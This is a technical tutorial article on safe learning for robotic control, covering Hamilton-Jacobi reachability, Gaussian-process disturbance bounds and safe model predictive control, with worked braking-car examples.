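# Safe Learning for Continuous Control: Reachability Analysis and Model Predictive Control with Learned Dynamics

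## What it means to learn control safely

Safe learning for control, a field between machine learning and control engineering, studies how machines such as drones, cars and robot arms can improve their own behaviour from data while they run, without ever entering a state that damages them or their surroundings. In reinforcement learning, the best-known way for a machine to learn a task, the machine tries actions, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. A bad trial is harmless in a simulator but can destroy a real aircraft. Akametalu (2018), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, describes NASA's X-15 Flight 191 of 1967, on which an adaptive control scheme began to oscillate and left the pilot unable to pitch the plane out of a dive. The plane broke apart and the pilot died.

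Engineers have often managed the danger of learning by controlling the surroundings. Akametalu lists a self-taught helicopter with a trained pilot ready to take over, a car that practised power slides on an empty test track, and an acrobatic drone inside a safety net. Such precautions are hard to reproduce on a street or in a hospital. A safety guarantee that holds there has to start from a mathematical description of how the machine moves and where it must never go.

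### State, input, dynamics and constraint

The *state* x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The *control input* u is what the controller sets, such as a motor's torque, within physical limits. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and input, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), or in continuous time the state's rate of change, ẋ = f(x, u). The *constraint set* is the set of states that the system must never leave. In the drone experiments in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014), the constraint set was the range of altitudes between 0.5 and 2.8 metres, because the room had a floor and a ceiling.

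Engineers rarely know f exactly, and they rarely know nothing about it. A common compromise is to write the dynamics as a known model plus an unknown remainder:

xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ, uₜ) + d(xₜ, uₜ)

Here h might come from textbook physics, and d, the *disturbance*, is whatever h leaves out. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) use this form in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, but write the disturbance as g. Akametalu and colleagues work in continuous time with ẋ = h(x) + g(x)u + d(x), where h and g are both known.

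The two forms differ slightly in a way that matters in practice. In the continuous-time version, d depends only on the state, so it can represent air drag or turbulence that varies from place to place. It does not quite fit a motor that delivers ten per cent less thrust than its data sheet specifies, because the missing thrust grows with the command. The discrete-time version covers this case directly.

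Either way, the system produces its own training data. The controller subtracts the state change predicted by the known model from the change it observes, and the difference is a noisy measurement of d at that point.

### Why satisfying the constraint now is not enough

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall and can brake at up to 8 m/s². Its state is its distance s to the wall and its speed v, and the constraint is s > 0. At 10 m/s, the car needs v²/(2·8) = 6.25 metres to stop. If it is one metre from the wall at that speed, it satisfies the constraint but will hit the wall about a tenth of a second later at roughly 9 m/s, whatever the controller does. To stop within that metre, it could be going no faster than 4 m/s.

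So checking the present state isn't enough to establish safety. A state is safe if some control strategy starting from it satisfies the constraint for all future time, and the *safe set* is the set of all such states. For the car, it is the region s > v²/16, which is much smaller than the region s > 0.

If the road is wet in places, the engineer can only be sure that the car can brake at 6 m/s² or more, so the car must stay in the region s > v²/12. When the car brakes fully at its true rate b, the distance s shrinks at rate v and the speed v falls at rate b, so the margin m = s − v²/12 changes at rate v(b/6 − 1). This rate is never negative when b is at least 6, so the margin cannot shrink and the car never reaches the wall.

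A *robust control invariant set* is a region in which some controller can keep the system despite any disturbance within the assumed bound. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), treats invariance as the central notion behind safety. Any such set that lies inside the constraint set contains only safe states. The set need not be large. For example, a car moving slowly along the middle of its lane under a simple steering rule is already in one, and such a rule serves as a *backup controller*.

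The wet road example also shows why learning helps. At one metre, the permitted speed fell from 4 to about 3.5 m/s only because the braking deceleration was uncertain. If measurements showed that the brakes always deliver 8 m/s², the permitted speed could return to 4 m/s. But if the engineer assumes 8 m/s² and the true value is 6, the computed "safe" set contains states from which the car will crash. A line of algebra gives the safe set for the car, but most systems have no such formula, so one has to compute the set numerically, for example by solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which describes a game between the controller and the worst disturbance.

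When the bound on the disturbance comes from data, certainty is usually out of reach. Koller and colleagues therefore ask for what they call δ-safety:

Pr[for all t: the state and the input satisfy their constraints] ≥ 1 − δ

Because "for all t" is inside the brackets, δ bounds the chance of any failure over the whole time of operation. A bound on each step alone would be much weaker. A controller that is safe with probability 0.99 at each step has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 23,000, of completing 1,000 independent steps without a violation.

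### Learning the disturbance with a Gaussian process

The controller needs an estimate of d and a measure of how wrong that estimate might be. Both methods get these from a *Gaussian process* (GP), a probability distribution over functions. Under a GP, the function's values at any finite number of points have a joint normal distribution (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, cited in Broderick's 2026 tutorial).

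Write z for the point at which one wants a prediction (a state, or a state with an input) and y for the list of n measured disturbances at the points z₁, …, zₙ, each with noise of variance λ². If the mean before any data is zero, the prediction at z is a normal distribution with

mean: μₙ(z) = kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + λ²I)⁻¹ y

variance: σₙ²(z) = k(z, z) − kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + λ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(z)

The *kernel* k gives the covariance that the engineer assumes, before seeing data, between the disturbances at any two points. Kₙ is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured points, kₙ(z) lists the kernel values between z and each measured point, and I is the identity matrix. If the state has several components, each has its own GP.

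The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at its prior value k(z, z) and falls by an amount that depends on how closely the data surround z. The variance does not depend on the measured values y, so with the kernel fixed, a surprising measurement moves the estimate without widening the error band.

Akametalu and colleagues use the squared exponential kernel, which in one dimension is

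k(z, z′) = σ_f² exp(−(z − z′)² / (2ℓ²))

The number σ_f describes the disturbance's typical size, and the length ℓ describes how far apart two points must be for the disturbance's values there to be largely unrelated. Other kernels encode other assumptions, such as that the function is linear or periodic.

Back to the car. Let d(p) be the braking power that the wet road takes away at position p. Assume σ_f = 1 m/s², ℓ = 5 m and measurement noise with standard deviation 0.1 m/s². The car brakes at p = 10 m and finds a shortfall of 0.8 m/s². Later it brakes at p = 20 m and finds 0.6. The formulas give these predictions, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

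| Position | After one measurement (m/s²) | After both (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.79 ± 0.10 | 0.79 ± 0.10 |
| 15 m | 0.48 ± 0.80 | 0.74 ± 0.60 |
| 20 m | 0.11 ± 0.99 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |
| 30 m | 0.00 ± 1.00 | 0.07 ± 0.99 |

We can check the entry for 15 m after one measurement by hand. The kernel value between 10 and 15 m is exp(−1/2) = 0.607, so the mean is 0.607 · 0.8/1.01 = 0.48 and the variance is 1 − 0.607²/1.01 = 0.64, which gives a standard deviation of 0.80.

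New data do not always enlarge the safe set. Suppose the engineer plans for a shortfall two standard deviations above the mean. Before any measurements, this leaves 8 − 2 = 6 m/s² of braking everywhere. After the first measurement, the figure rises to 7.0 m/s² at 10 m but drops slightly, to 5.9 m/s², at 15 m, because the measurement raised the expected shortfall there and did little to reduce the uncertainty.

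Far from the data, the prediction returns to the known model, give or take σ_f, which is an assumption. Had the engineer set σ_f to 0.5, the band at 30 m would be half as wide, and neither measurement would have been strong evidence against that choice. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulated terrain profile that has a stretch without measurements. A well-tuned GP shows a wider band across the gap, while wrong hyperparameters (the kernel's adjustable numbers, such as σ_f and ℓ) can bias the mean and make the band too narrow. Akametalu and colleagues choose their hyperparameters by maximising the likelihood of the recorded data, which is standard practice but guarantees nothing about regions without data. A band that holds with high probability at each point separately may still fail somewhere, so the proofs need *uniform* bounds, which hold at all points at once.

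### Planning a few steps ahead

*Model predictive control* (MPC) chooses inputs by repeated short-term planning. At every step, the controller measures the state and searches for the sequence of inputs over the next T steps, the *horizon*, that minimises a cost while keeping the predicted states within the constraints. It applies only the first input, then measures and plans again, so each new measurement corrects the errors of the last prediction. Because the horizon is finite, a plan can satisfy every constraint and still end in a state from which a later violation is unavoidable. For example, suppose the car is 10 metres from the wall, travelling at 10 m/s on a dry road, and each plan covers half a second. A plan to coast breaks no constraint, but it ends 5 metres from the wall, where the car can no longer stop in time. The usual solution is to require every plan to end in a *terminal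 set*, a region in which a known controller is safe from then on.

### Unknown disturbance and unknown constraint

So far, the engineer has known where the wall was but not exactly how the car would move. The reverse problem also occurs. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) considers a rover on unmapped terrain. It assumes a finite number of places and exact knowledge of where each move leads. Each place also has an unknown safety feature (based on steepness, for example), which must stay above a threshold. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) writes the general form of this constraint as q(x) ≥ 0, with q unknown.

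The same GP formulas apply to both problems, but the GP models a different function in each, so a proof for one problem does not transfer to the other. When the constraint is unknown, the GP predicts whether a place is safe, and an exact search finds the route there and back. When the disturbance is unknown, the forbidden places are known, but the GP predicts where the next step will land, and the error from each step carries into the next.

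Unknown dynamics can sometimes be treated as an unknown constraint, though. Turchetta and colleagues mention a flying robot whose controller has adjustable settings, where nobody knows in advance which settings produce safe flights. The unknown dynamics still matter, but only through the unknown constraint on the settings. But a whole flight then gives only as much information about q as one measurement.

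Both problems require a safe place to start, or the system may fail on its first action. They also require the unknown function to be somewhat smooth, because otherwise a measurement at one point would provide no information about nearby points.

### Staying safe and exploring completely

Akametalu and colleagues learn a bound on the disturbance from data with a Gaussian process, recompute the safe set, and monitor during operation whether the bound still matches the system's behavior. Inside the safe set, any learning algorithm can choose actions without restriction. Earlier methods computed safe sets from a fixed, pessimistic bound, which can leave the learner almost no room to explore and voids the safety guarantee if it is wrong. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues developed the method further in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) and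 had a drone learn a flight controller without crashing.

Koller and colleagues, at Freiburg and ETH Zurich, wanted a predictive controller that could leave a small region known to be safe, collect data, and always have a way back. At every step, their algorithm, SafeMPC, plans a trajectory back to the safe region. If it can't find a new one, it uses the last valid one. They tested it on a simulated pendulum.

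Both papers prove, under their assumptions, that the system stays safe, but not that it will learn everything it safely could. A car that never leaves its garage, for example, is perfectly safe but learns nothing. Koller and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their own backup controller satisfies the safety requirement "trivially and conservatively".

Turchetta and colleagues give the missing property a precise form for the rover. Let S₀ be the set of places known to be safe at the start, and Sₜ the set that the algorithm has classified as safe after t rounds. Let R(ε) be everything that one could add to S₀, step by step, if one knew the safety feature to within ε at each place already in the set, and if one accepted only places with a safe path there and a safe path back. Exploration is complete and safe if

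R(ε) ⊆ lim Sₜ ⊆ R(0)

and the rover never visits an unsafe place. The right-hand inclusion forbids the algorithm to call an unsafe place safe. The left-hand one is the *exploration guarantee*: whatever can be found safely at accuracy ε, the algorithm finds in the end. The tolerance ε is unavoidable because the measurements are noisy. And the demand for a path back is invariance again, on a map with finitely many places.

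Such a guarantee is much harder to get for continuous states. Turchetta and colleagues noted in 2019 that the work of Akametalu, Koller and their co-authors had safety guarantees, while the exploration guarantees then available relied on dividing the space into cells and measuring wherever the model was least certain.

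## Computing the safe set as a game against the worst disturbance

Akametalu and colleagues get their safety guarantee from a calculation done before the system acts. For each state x, the engineer specifies a set D(x) of values that the disturbance might take. The calculation finds the states from which the controller can keep the system inside the constraint set K forever, whichever of those values occur. Mathematically, this is a game in which one player picks the control input u and the other picks the disturbance d from D(x). The second player wins if the system ever leaves K.

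Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that treating disturbances such as gusts of wind as an opponent is a way of covering every case, even though real gusts don't act strategically. One of the possible disturbances is the worst for the chosen control, and a controller that copes with that one copes with all the others.

The *discriminating kernel* of K is the set of states from which the controller wins. It is the largest robust control invariant set inside K, and so the largest safe set that one can certify with the bound D(x). Some safe states may lie outside it, because the true disturbance is usually milder than the worst one D(x) allows.

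### A margin for every state

Winning and losing are yes-or-no outcomes, which are awkward to compute over a continuous space. The usual remedy is to replace them with a number. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the edge of K, counted as positive inside K and negative outside. The score of a trajectory is the smallest value of l along it, so a trajectory that ever leaves K has a negative score. The *safety value function* V(x) is the score from x when the controller does its best and the disturbance is at its worst:

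V(x) = min over disturbance strategies, max over control signals, of the smallest l(x(t)) for t ≥ 0

The discriminating kernel is then the set where V(x) ≥ 0.

For a car approaching a wall, the state is the distance s and the speed v, and the margin l is simply s. Suppose the brakes can slow the car by up to 2 m/s², while effects missing from the model, such as a slope or a tailwind, can change its acceleration by up to D in either direction. In the worst case, full braking slows the car by only 2 − D, so its stopping distance is v²/(2(2 − D)) and

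V(s, v) = s − v²/(2(2 − D))

At 4 m/s, the stopping distance is 8 m for D = 1, 4.44 m for D = 0.2 and 4 m for D = 0. A car 5 m from the wall at that speed is therefore inside the kernel for D = 0.2 (V = 0.56) and D = 0 (V = 1), but outside it for D = 1 (V = −3).

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

For systems without such a formula, the engineer builds V up from short games to long ones. Suppose we know V(x, τ), the value of a game that lasts τ seconds, and want the value of a game that lasts a little longer, by a time Δ. During the extra time, the state moves from x to about x + Δ·f(x, u, d). The smallest margin in the longer game is either the margin right now or the smallest margin in the τ seconds after the move:

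V(x, τ + Δ) = min{ l(x), max_u min_d V(x + Δ·f(x, u, d), τ) }

The calculation starts from V(x, 0) = l(x). Akametalu runs the recursion on a grid of states, interpolating between grid points, until V stops changing.

A differential equation follows in two steps. First, a longer game offers more chances for the margin to fall, so V can only decrease as τ grows. This allows us to write V(x, τ) in place of l(x) on the right-hand side without changing the result. Second, over a short step V changes by about Δ·∇V·f, where the gradient ∇V lists the slopes of V in each component of the state. Subtracting V(x, τ) from both sides, dividing by Δ and letting Δ shrink to zero gives

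∂V/∂τ = min{ 0, max_u min_d ∇V(x, τ)·f(x, u, d) }

This is the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs (HJI) equation*. The quantity ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves.

The maximum over u picks the safest action, so the engineer doesn't have to guess in advance what kind of action that will be. In Akametalu's example, a car approaching a yellow light must not be in the intersection when the light turns red. From some states the car has to accelerate at full throttle, from others it has to brake hard, and from some neither works.

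The minimum over d is inside the maximum, so it finds the worst disturbance for that action. The disturbance player therefore has a small advantage, because it can respond to the control input at the same instant, though not to future ones. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, accept this advantage because it can only make the computed unsafe set too large. The advantage disappears when u and d enter the dynamics in separate terms, as they do for the car, but it can matter when they are multiplied together. For example, if ẋ = u·d and both can only be +1 or −1, whichever player moves second decides the direction of motion.

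The outer minimum with zero prevents V from rising as the horizon grows. Without it, the equation would describe a game that counts only the margin at the final moment, and a car that crashed through a barrier and came out on the other side would count as safe. Mitchell and colleagues handle this by giving the disturbance player one more input, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the dynamics. Setting it to zero freezes the car inside the barrier until the game ends, and minimising over this input produces the minimum with zero. This let them prove that the solution describes the safe and unsafe states exactly. Of two earlier equations from the same circle of researchers, one could have solutions with jumps, which are hard to approximate numerically, and the other worked only for convex problems.

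For the car at 5 m and 4 m/s, V changes with the length of the game as follows:

| Horizon τ | D = 0 | D = 0.2 | D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 s | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.50 |
| 2 s | 1.00 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 3 s | 1.00 | 0.56 | −2.50 |
| 4 s or more | 1.00 | 0.56 | −3.00 |

Each column stops changing once the car has had time to stop, so ∂V/∂τ = 0 from then on and the result holds for all time. With D = 1, a one-second horizon would have classified the state as safe, although the car hits the wall after about 1.5 seconds under the worst disturbance.

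### Backward and forward reachability

The HJI calculation works backwards in time from the forbidden states. A *backward reachable set* contains the states from which the system can end up in a given target. When the target is the forbidden states and the controller tries to avoid them, this set contains the states from which the worst disturbance can force a failure. The remaining states are the discriminating kernel. A *forward reachable set* contains the states that may follow from the present one.

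If the car starts at 10 m and 4 m/s with D = 1 and brakes fully for one second, its true deceleration lies between 1 and 3 m/s². The forward set after that second contains distances from 6.5 to 7.5 m and speeds from 1 to 3 m/s. The backward calculation instead gives the whole region s < v²/2, from which the worst disturbance forces a collision.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the backward calculation to two aircraft that must stay five nautical miles apart. The backward reachable set extends many miles ahead of an aircraft but not far behind it, because aircraft always move forward. In roughly 1,600 cases based on data from the Oakland control centre in California, the method detected every potential conflict and gave three false alarms.

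Mitchell proves in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* that either direction can verify safety if the only free input is a disturbance. If the question is whether some control input keeps the system safe, only the backward calculation always gives the right answer, and it has to cover every moment up to the horizon, not just the last one. Many writers call this version a *reachable tube*. The corresponding forward construction checks separately whether some input avoids each forbidden state, but an input that avoids one part of an obstacle may hit another part.

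Once a planner has fixed its control inputs, only the disturbance can still vary, so a forward set is enough. SafeMPC takes this approach.

Backward calculations, however, amplify small errors when the system is strongly stable. Trajectories in such a system converge as time runs forward, so they spread apart when traced backward, and the errors grow with them. If the distance between trajectories shrinks exponentially at a rate of 1 per second, tracing them back over five seconds multiplies an error by e⁵, or about 148.

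### Free action inside, safe action at the boundary

Once V is available, the rule for using it is short:

- if V(x) > 0, the learner may apply any action
- otherwise, the controller applies u*(x), the action that achieves the maximum in the HJI equation

Akametalu and colleagues call this simple safety filter the *least restrictive* control law. With D = 1, the learner can accelerate, coast or brake freely while s > v²/2, and full braking begins when s = v²/2.

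The rule is least restrictive in where it intervenes, but when it does intervene, it replaces the learner's action entirely with u*. At the boundary, any action that keeps V from falling would be enough, and Fisac and colleagues note that one could instead apply the permitted action closest to the learner's choice. They use u* because it raises V fastest, which helps if the model is somewhat wrong. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) argues instead that the optimal safe policy is often too restrictive to serve as a filter. Switching between the learner's action and u* can also make the system chatter at the boundary.

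### Why the level sets are invariant

Akametalu and colleagues prove that, for any α ≥ 0, the set of states with V(x) ≥ α is robust control invariant. The guarantee depends on this lemma.

1. Once V has converged, ∂V/∂τ = 0, so the right-hand side of the HJI equation is zero.
2. The term max_u min_d ∇V·f therefore cannot be negative. In every state, some action keeps V from falling under every disturbance within the bound.
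3. If the system starts with V ≥ α and the controller keeps applying that action, V never drops below α.

This proof has a gap, because V can have kinks where ∇V does not exist. In the yellow-light example, a kink appears where braking and accelerating are equally good. Akametalu and colleagues point out that V has a gradient almost everywhere, but a trajectory could still run along a kink. Mathematicians therefore interpret the HJI equation through *viscosity solutions*, a definition of "solution" that allows kinks and still singles out the right function.

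One can also argue directly from the definition of V, without gradients. If V(x) ≥ α, the controller can keep the smallest margin over the whole future at α or more (or arbitrarily close to α, if no single control signal is best). The future from any later moment is part of that future, so its smallest margin cannot be lower.

A bigger problem is that V can jump. Mitchell and colleagues state that V is continuous for any finite horizon, but continuity can fail in the limit as the horizon grows. An example is ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 0.5, no disturbance, and K the interval from −1 to 1. When |x| ≤ 0.5, the control can stop the state from drifting outwards, so V = 1 − |x|, which is still 0.5 at the edge of the safe set. Beyond that edge, the state diverges whatever the control does, and V is far below zero. The safe set is still invariant, but V never equals zero, so a filter that waits for V to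 reach zero would let the learner push the system out.

*Reach-Avoid Differential Games Based on Invariant Generation* (2018) notes that the equation may also have more than one solution when such jumps occur. One remedy is to discount the future so that later margins count for less. For the related problem of reaching a target, *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proves that the discounted value is the only bounded, continuous solution of its equation, even over an infinite horizon.

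### The bound matters only at the boundary

Earlier work assumed that, everywhere in K, the disturbance stayed within its bound. Akametalu and colleagues show that the guarantee holds under a weaker condition. It is enough for the true disturbance to stay within the bound on the boundary of a closed set that is invariant under that bound. Trajectories are continuous, so the system can leave the set only by crossing its boundary. There, the safe action keeps the system in the set under every disturbance within the bound, including the true one.

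Suppose D = 1, but the car's brakes work badly when it is moving slower than 1 m/s and is more than 2 m from the wall, so that the true disturbance exceeds the bound in those states. The car may then speed up unexpectedly. But on the boundary s = v²/2, a car slower than 1 m/s is less than half a metre from the wall, so none of the states with bad brakes is on the boundary. Before it could hit the wall, the car would have to reach the boundary, where the brakes work as assumed.

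The same reasoning applies to every nonnegative level of V. If the bound fails somewhere on the curve V = 0 but holds everywhere on V = 2, the car is safe if it starts with V ≥ 2 and the filter intervenes at V = 2, two metres earlier. One valid level is enough, but the theorem does not identify it, so Akametalu and colleagues have to look for it by checking measurements during operation.

### What a loose bound costs

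A large D is the cautious choice, but it takes away space and speed:

| Bound D (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 4 m/s | Highest permitted speed 4 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 m | 4.0 m/s |
| 0.2 | 4.44 m | 3.8 m/s |
| 1 | 8 m | 2.8 m/s |
| 1.9 | 80 m | 0.9 m/s |

If the true disturbance never exceeds 0.2 m/s² but the engineer assumes 1, the filter intervenes 3.56 m too early. It then keeps a learner that wants to arrive quickly on the curve s = v²/2, which means braking at 1 m/s². From 8 m away, the car takes 4 seconds to reach the wall and stop there, instead of 3.1 seconds with the tighter bound. The learner also collects no data in the states between the two boundaries.

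The distance grows without limit as D approaches the braking power. At D = 2 only a stationary car is safe. Above that, the kernel is empty even if the real car would be controllable, because the assumed disturbance could push a parked car into the wall.

If we instead assume a disturbance of 0.2 when the true value is 1, a car moving at 4 m/s that starts braking 4.44 m from the wall hits it at about 2.7 m/s.

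### Whether the premises hold on a real machine

The proof assumes that V is the exact solution of the HJI equation, but a computer only approximates it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their method aims for the most accurate answer, so its error can go either way and some doomed states may get a positive V. They compared their result with about 240,000 exactly known boundary points in a three-dimensional pursuit game. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was below 3% of a cell. Raising the threshold for V by the width of a cell would have covered nearly all of that error, but this check is impossible for a new system whose exact solution is unknown.

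Some methods guarantee the sign of the error in the computed set. Mitchell and colleagues mention algorithms from viability theory that do this but give a coarser boundary. For linear systems, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) computes provable inner and outer approximations of the true set. The amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, whereas on a grid it grows exponentially. Vertovec, Ober-Blöbaum and Margellos (2022), in *Verification of safety critical control policies using kernel methods*, model the error in V with a Gaussian process and use the confidence of its predictions to decide when the safe controller should take over. This works for nonlinear systems, but it gives a statistical estimate rather than a proof.

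The proof also assumes that the controller knows the exact state. In the drone experiments of Akametalu and colleagues, a motion-capture system measured the state, but few machines outside a laboratory can measure theirs as accurately. A margin can restore the guarantee only if the engineer can bound the measurement error. Suppose the car's sensors can be wrong by up to 0.3 m and 0.1 m/s. At a measured 4 m/s with D = 1, the true speed could be 4.1 m/s, which adds 0.4 m to the stopping distance. Together with the 0.3 m position error, this means the filter should intervene when the measured V falls to about 0.7 m rather than zero.

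Timing causes a similar loss. The rule requires the controller to switch at the instant the state reaches the boundary, but the drone's controller ran at 30 Hz. If the car's controller ran at that rate and the learner accelerated at 2 m/s² with the worst disturbance behind it, V would drop by 0.54 m between two control steps. Again, the filter can act earlier by that amount. Motors and brakes also need time to respond, and at 4 m/s a delay of 0.15 seconds uses up a further 0.6 m. Akametalu and colleagues dealt with their drone's lag, which had a time constant of 0.15 seconds, by adding rotor speed to the state. The calculation then accounts for the lag, but the extra dimension greatly increases the computation required.

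The hardest assumption to guarantee is that the disturbance stays within its bound, at least on one level set. A bound wide enough to make this likely can reduce performance more than the uncertainty justifies. Mitchell and colleagues note that the game allows an unknown parameter to jump at any moment, which is too pessimistic if the parameter is constant. Allowing jumps makes no difference for the braking car, because the worst disturbance is a steady push anyway, but it makes a great difference for a load swinging from a crane without friction. A steady wind that would hold the load at an offset c pushes it, from rest, no further than 2c. An equally strong wind that reverses at the end of every swing drives it to 2c, 4c, 6c and so on without limit.

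A measurement can at least confirm the bound for a while. Fisac and colleagues show that if the measured disturbance lies strictly inside the bound, it stays inside for at least the distance to the edge of the bound divided by the fastest rate at which the disturbance and the bound can change as the system moves. If the car measures 0.5 m/s² against a bound of 1 m/s², moves at no more than 4 m/s, and the disturbance and the bound together change by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre, the bound is certain to hold for the next 1.25 seconds. However, the engineer has to know that rate of change, which is one more assumption when the effect is missing from the model.

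## When the error bounds of a learned model can be trusted

A GP's bound on the disturbance has the form μ(z) ± βσ(z), where the engineer chooses β. The safety proofs require the true disturbance to stay inside this band wherever the system might go. How large β must be depends on what the engineer assumes about the disturbance.

### One point and all points at once

A common choice is β = 2, which Akametalu and colleagues use for their disturbance sets. A normally distributed quantity lies within two standard deviations of its mean with probability 95.45%. But the chance that 100 independent quantities all do so is 0.9545¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. To keep all 100 inside the band with probability 95%, it has to extend about 3.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

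Correlation between nearby points makes this problem less severe. On the wet road, the kernel's length ℓ was 5 m, so the braking shortfalls at two points 10 cm apart have a correlation of 0.9998, and the second point adds almost no new chance of failure. Rice's formula, which counts how often a smooth random function crosses a given level, gives an average of 0.86 exits from the two-sigma band over a 100-metre stretch of this road without measurements. The shortfall therefore has a roughly 40% chance of staying inside the band along the whole stretch. This is much better than 1%, but reaching 95% still requires widening the band to about 3.1 standard deviations.

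These figures all assume that nature drew the disturbance at random from the GP. In reality there is one road, and the engineer picked the GP. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that a safety guarantee has to hold for that one fixed function, with chance entering only through the measurement noise. The proofs then need a β for which

Pr[for all z and all n: |d(z) − μₙ(z)| ≤ βₙσₙ(z)] ≥ 1 − δ

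The error bound must hold "for all n" because the controller updates the GP after each measurement, and any update could produce a band that doesn't contain the true function.

### A measure of complexity

No β can achieve this for every conceivable disturbance, so the engineer has to limit how complicated the disturbance may be. The usual measure is its norm in the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), the space of functions that one can build from the kernel:

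d(z) = α₁k(z, z₁) + α₂k(z, z₂) + …

The squared norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs i and j. With σ_f = 1, a single bump of height 0.8 on the wet road has norm 0.8.

Steep changes make the norm large. Suppose the shortfall is 1 m/s² at one point and −1 at another, where the brakes work better than the model predicts. If the points are 10 m apart, the norm is at least 1.5. If they are 1 m apart, it is at least 10, because fitting both values requires subtracting two nearly identical bumps with large weights. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains the effect by splitting the function into slow and fast components. The norm divides the squared weight of each component by a number that is tiny for the fast ones.

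The norm also depends on the kernel. With ℓ = 1 m instead of 5 m, the same change within one metre requires a norm of only about 2.2.

As Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) recall in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, if the measurements have no noise, a function with RKHS norm at most B that passes through all of them differs from the GP's mean at z by at most Bσ(z). Assuming a bounded norm is quite different from assuming a random road, as above, because with the squared exponential kernel, a function drawn at random from the GP has an infinite norm with probability one.

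### The bound behind SafeMPC

Koller and colleagues assume that the disturbance has a norm of at most B and use the factor

βₙ = B + 4λ√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here δ is the permitted probability of failure. The noise must be *sub-Gaussian*, which means roughly that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation λ. The *information capacity* γₙ is the most information that n measurements could give about the function if taken in the best places. With σ_f = 1 and λ = 0.1, one measurement gives ½ln(1 + 1/0.01) = 2.3 units. A second one far away adds another 2.3, but one at the same place adds only 0.3. Finding the best places exactly is computationally intractable in general, though a greedy search gives a good approximation. For many common kernels, γₙ grows more slowly than n.

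For λ = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 3.74 and the noise term is 1.5, so β is about 2.5 if B = 1 and about 11.5 if B = 10. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 would add only 0.2 to β in either case, whereas any error in B changes β by the full size of that error.

The formula is unreliable when the noise is small. β multiplies a standard deviation, so it should have no units, but λ has the units of the disturbance. Switching from metres to centimetres therefore changes β. If λ = 0.01, B = 1, and the controller has taken one measurement, the formula gives a β of about 1.15. At the measured point, the GP's error is almost exactly the noise in that measurement, and normally distributed noise exceeds 1.15 standard deviations about a quarter of the time.

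A closely related theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan, as Fiedler and colleagues restate it, requires the GP to assume a noise variance of at least 1. They also give a version for any noise level, which follows from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

βₙ = B + (R/λ)√(ln det(I + Kₙ/λ²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

R is the sub-Gaussian bound on the actual noise, and λ is now the noise standard deviation that the GP assumes. The determinant measures how much information the actual data provide, and its logarithm is at most 2γₙ. If R = λ and γₙ = 10, the two factors above rise from 2.5 and 11.5 to at most 6.1 and 15.1.

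For the car's two measurements, at 10 and 20 m, the logarithm is 9.2, so β = 4.9 if B = 1. Halfway between the measurements, the bound then guarantees 4.3 m/s² of braking, compared with 6.1 m/s² for a two-sigma band. If B = 10, β is 13.9 and the bound doesn't guarantee any braking.

### Wrong kernels and badly behaved noise

Schoellig and colleagues list a prior mean, a kernel and a noise model as the prior knowledge that a GP needs. The theorem requires the engineer to choose the kernel in advance, which rules out the usual practice of fitting it to the data. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) tests what happens if the kernel's assumed length scale is too long. They generated 50 functions with a length scale of 0.2, modelled them with a length scale of 0.5, and repeated the learning 10,000 times per function. Of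 the 50 functions, 6 left the error band more often than δ allows at δ = 0.01, and 13 did at δ = 0.0001. A simpler way of generating the test functions produced no such failures, so a simulation without failures may only mean that its test functions were too easy.

Fiedler and colleagues also prove a wider bound that allows for a wrong kernel. It held in every repetition, but the band was about 95 wide on average. A band that wide would be useless to a controller, since the example function they plot has a norm of 2, which keeps its values between −2 and 2.

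Assuming too short a length ℓ is harmless only if the norm bound B is still large enough. They state that it is harmless because a kernel with a shorter length can build every function that one with a longer length can, but doing so can require a larger norm. For example, a shortfall of 1 m/s² at both 10 and 20 m requires a norm of at least 1.0 if ℓ = 50 m, but at least 1.3 if ℓ = 5 m. An engineer who shortens ℓ to be cautious therefore has to raise B as well.

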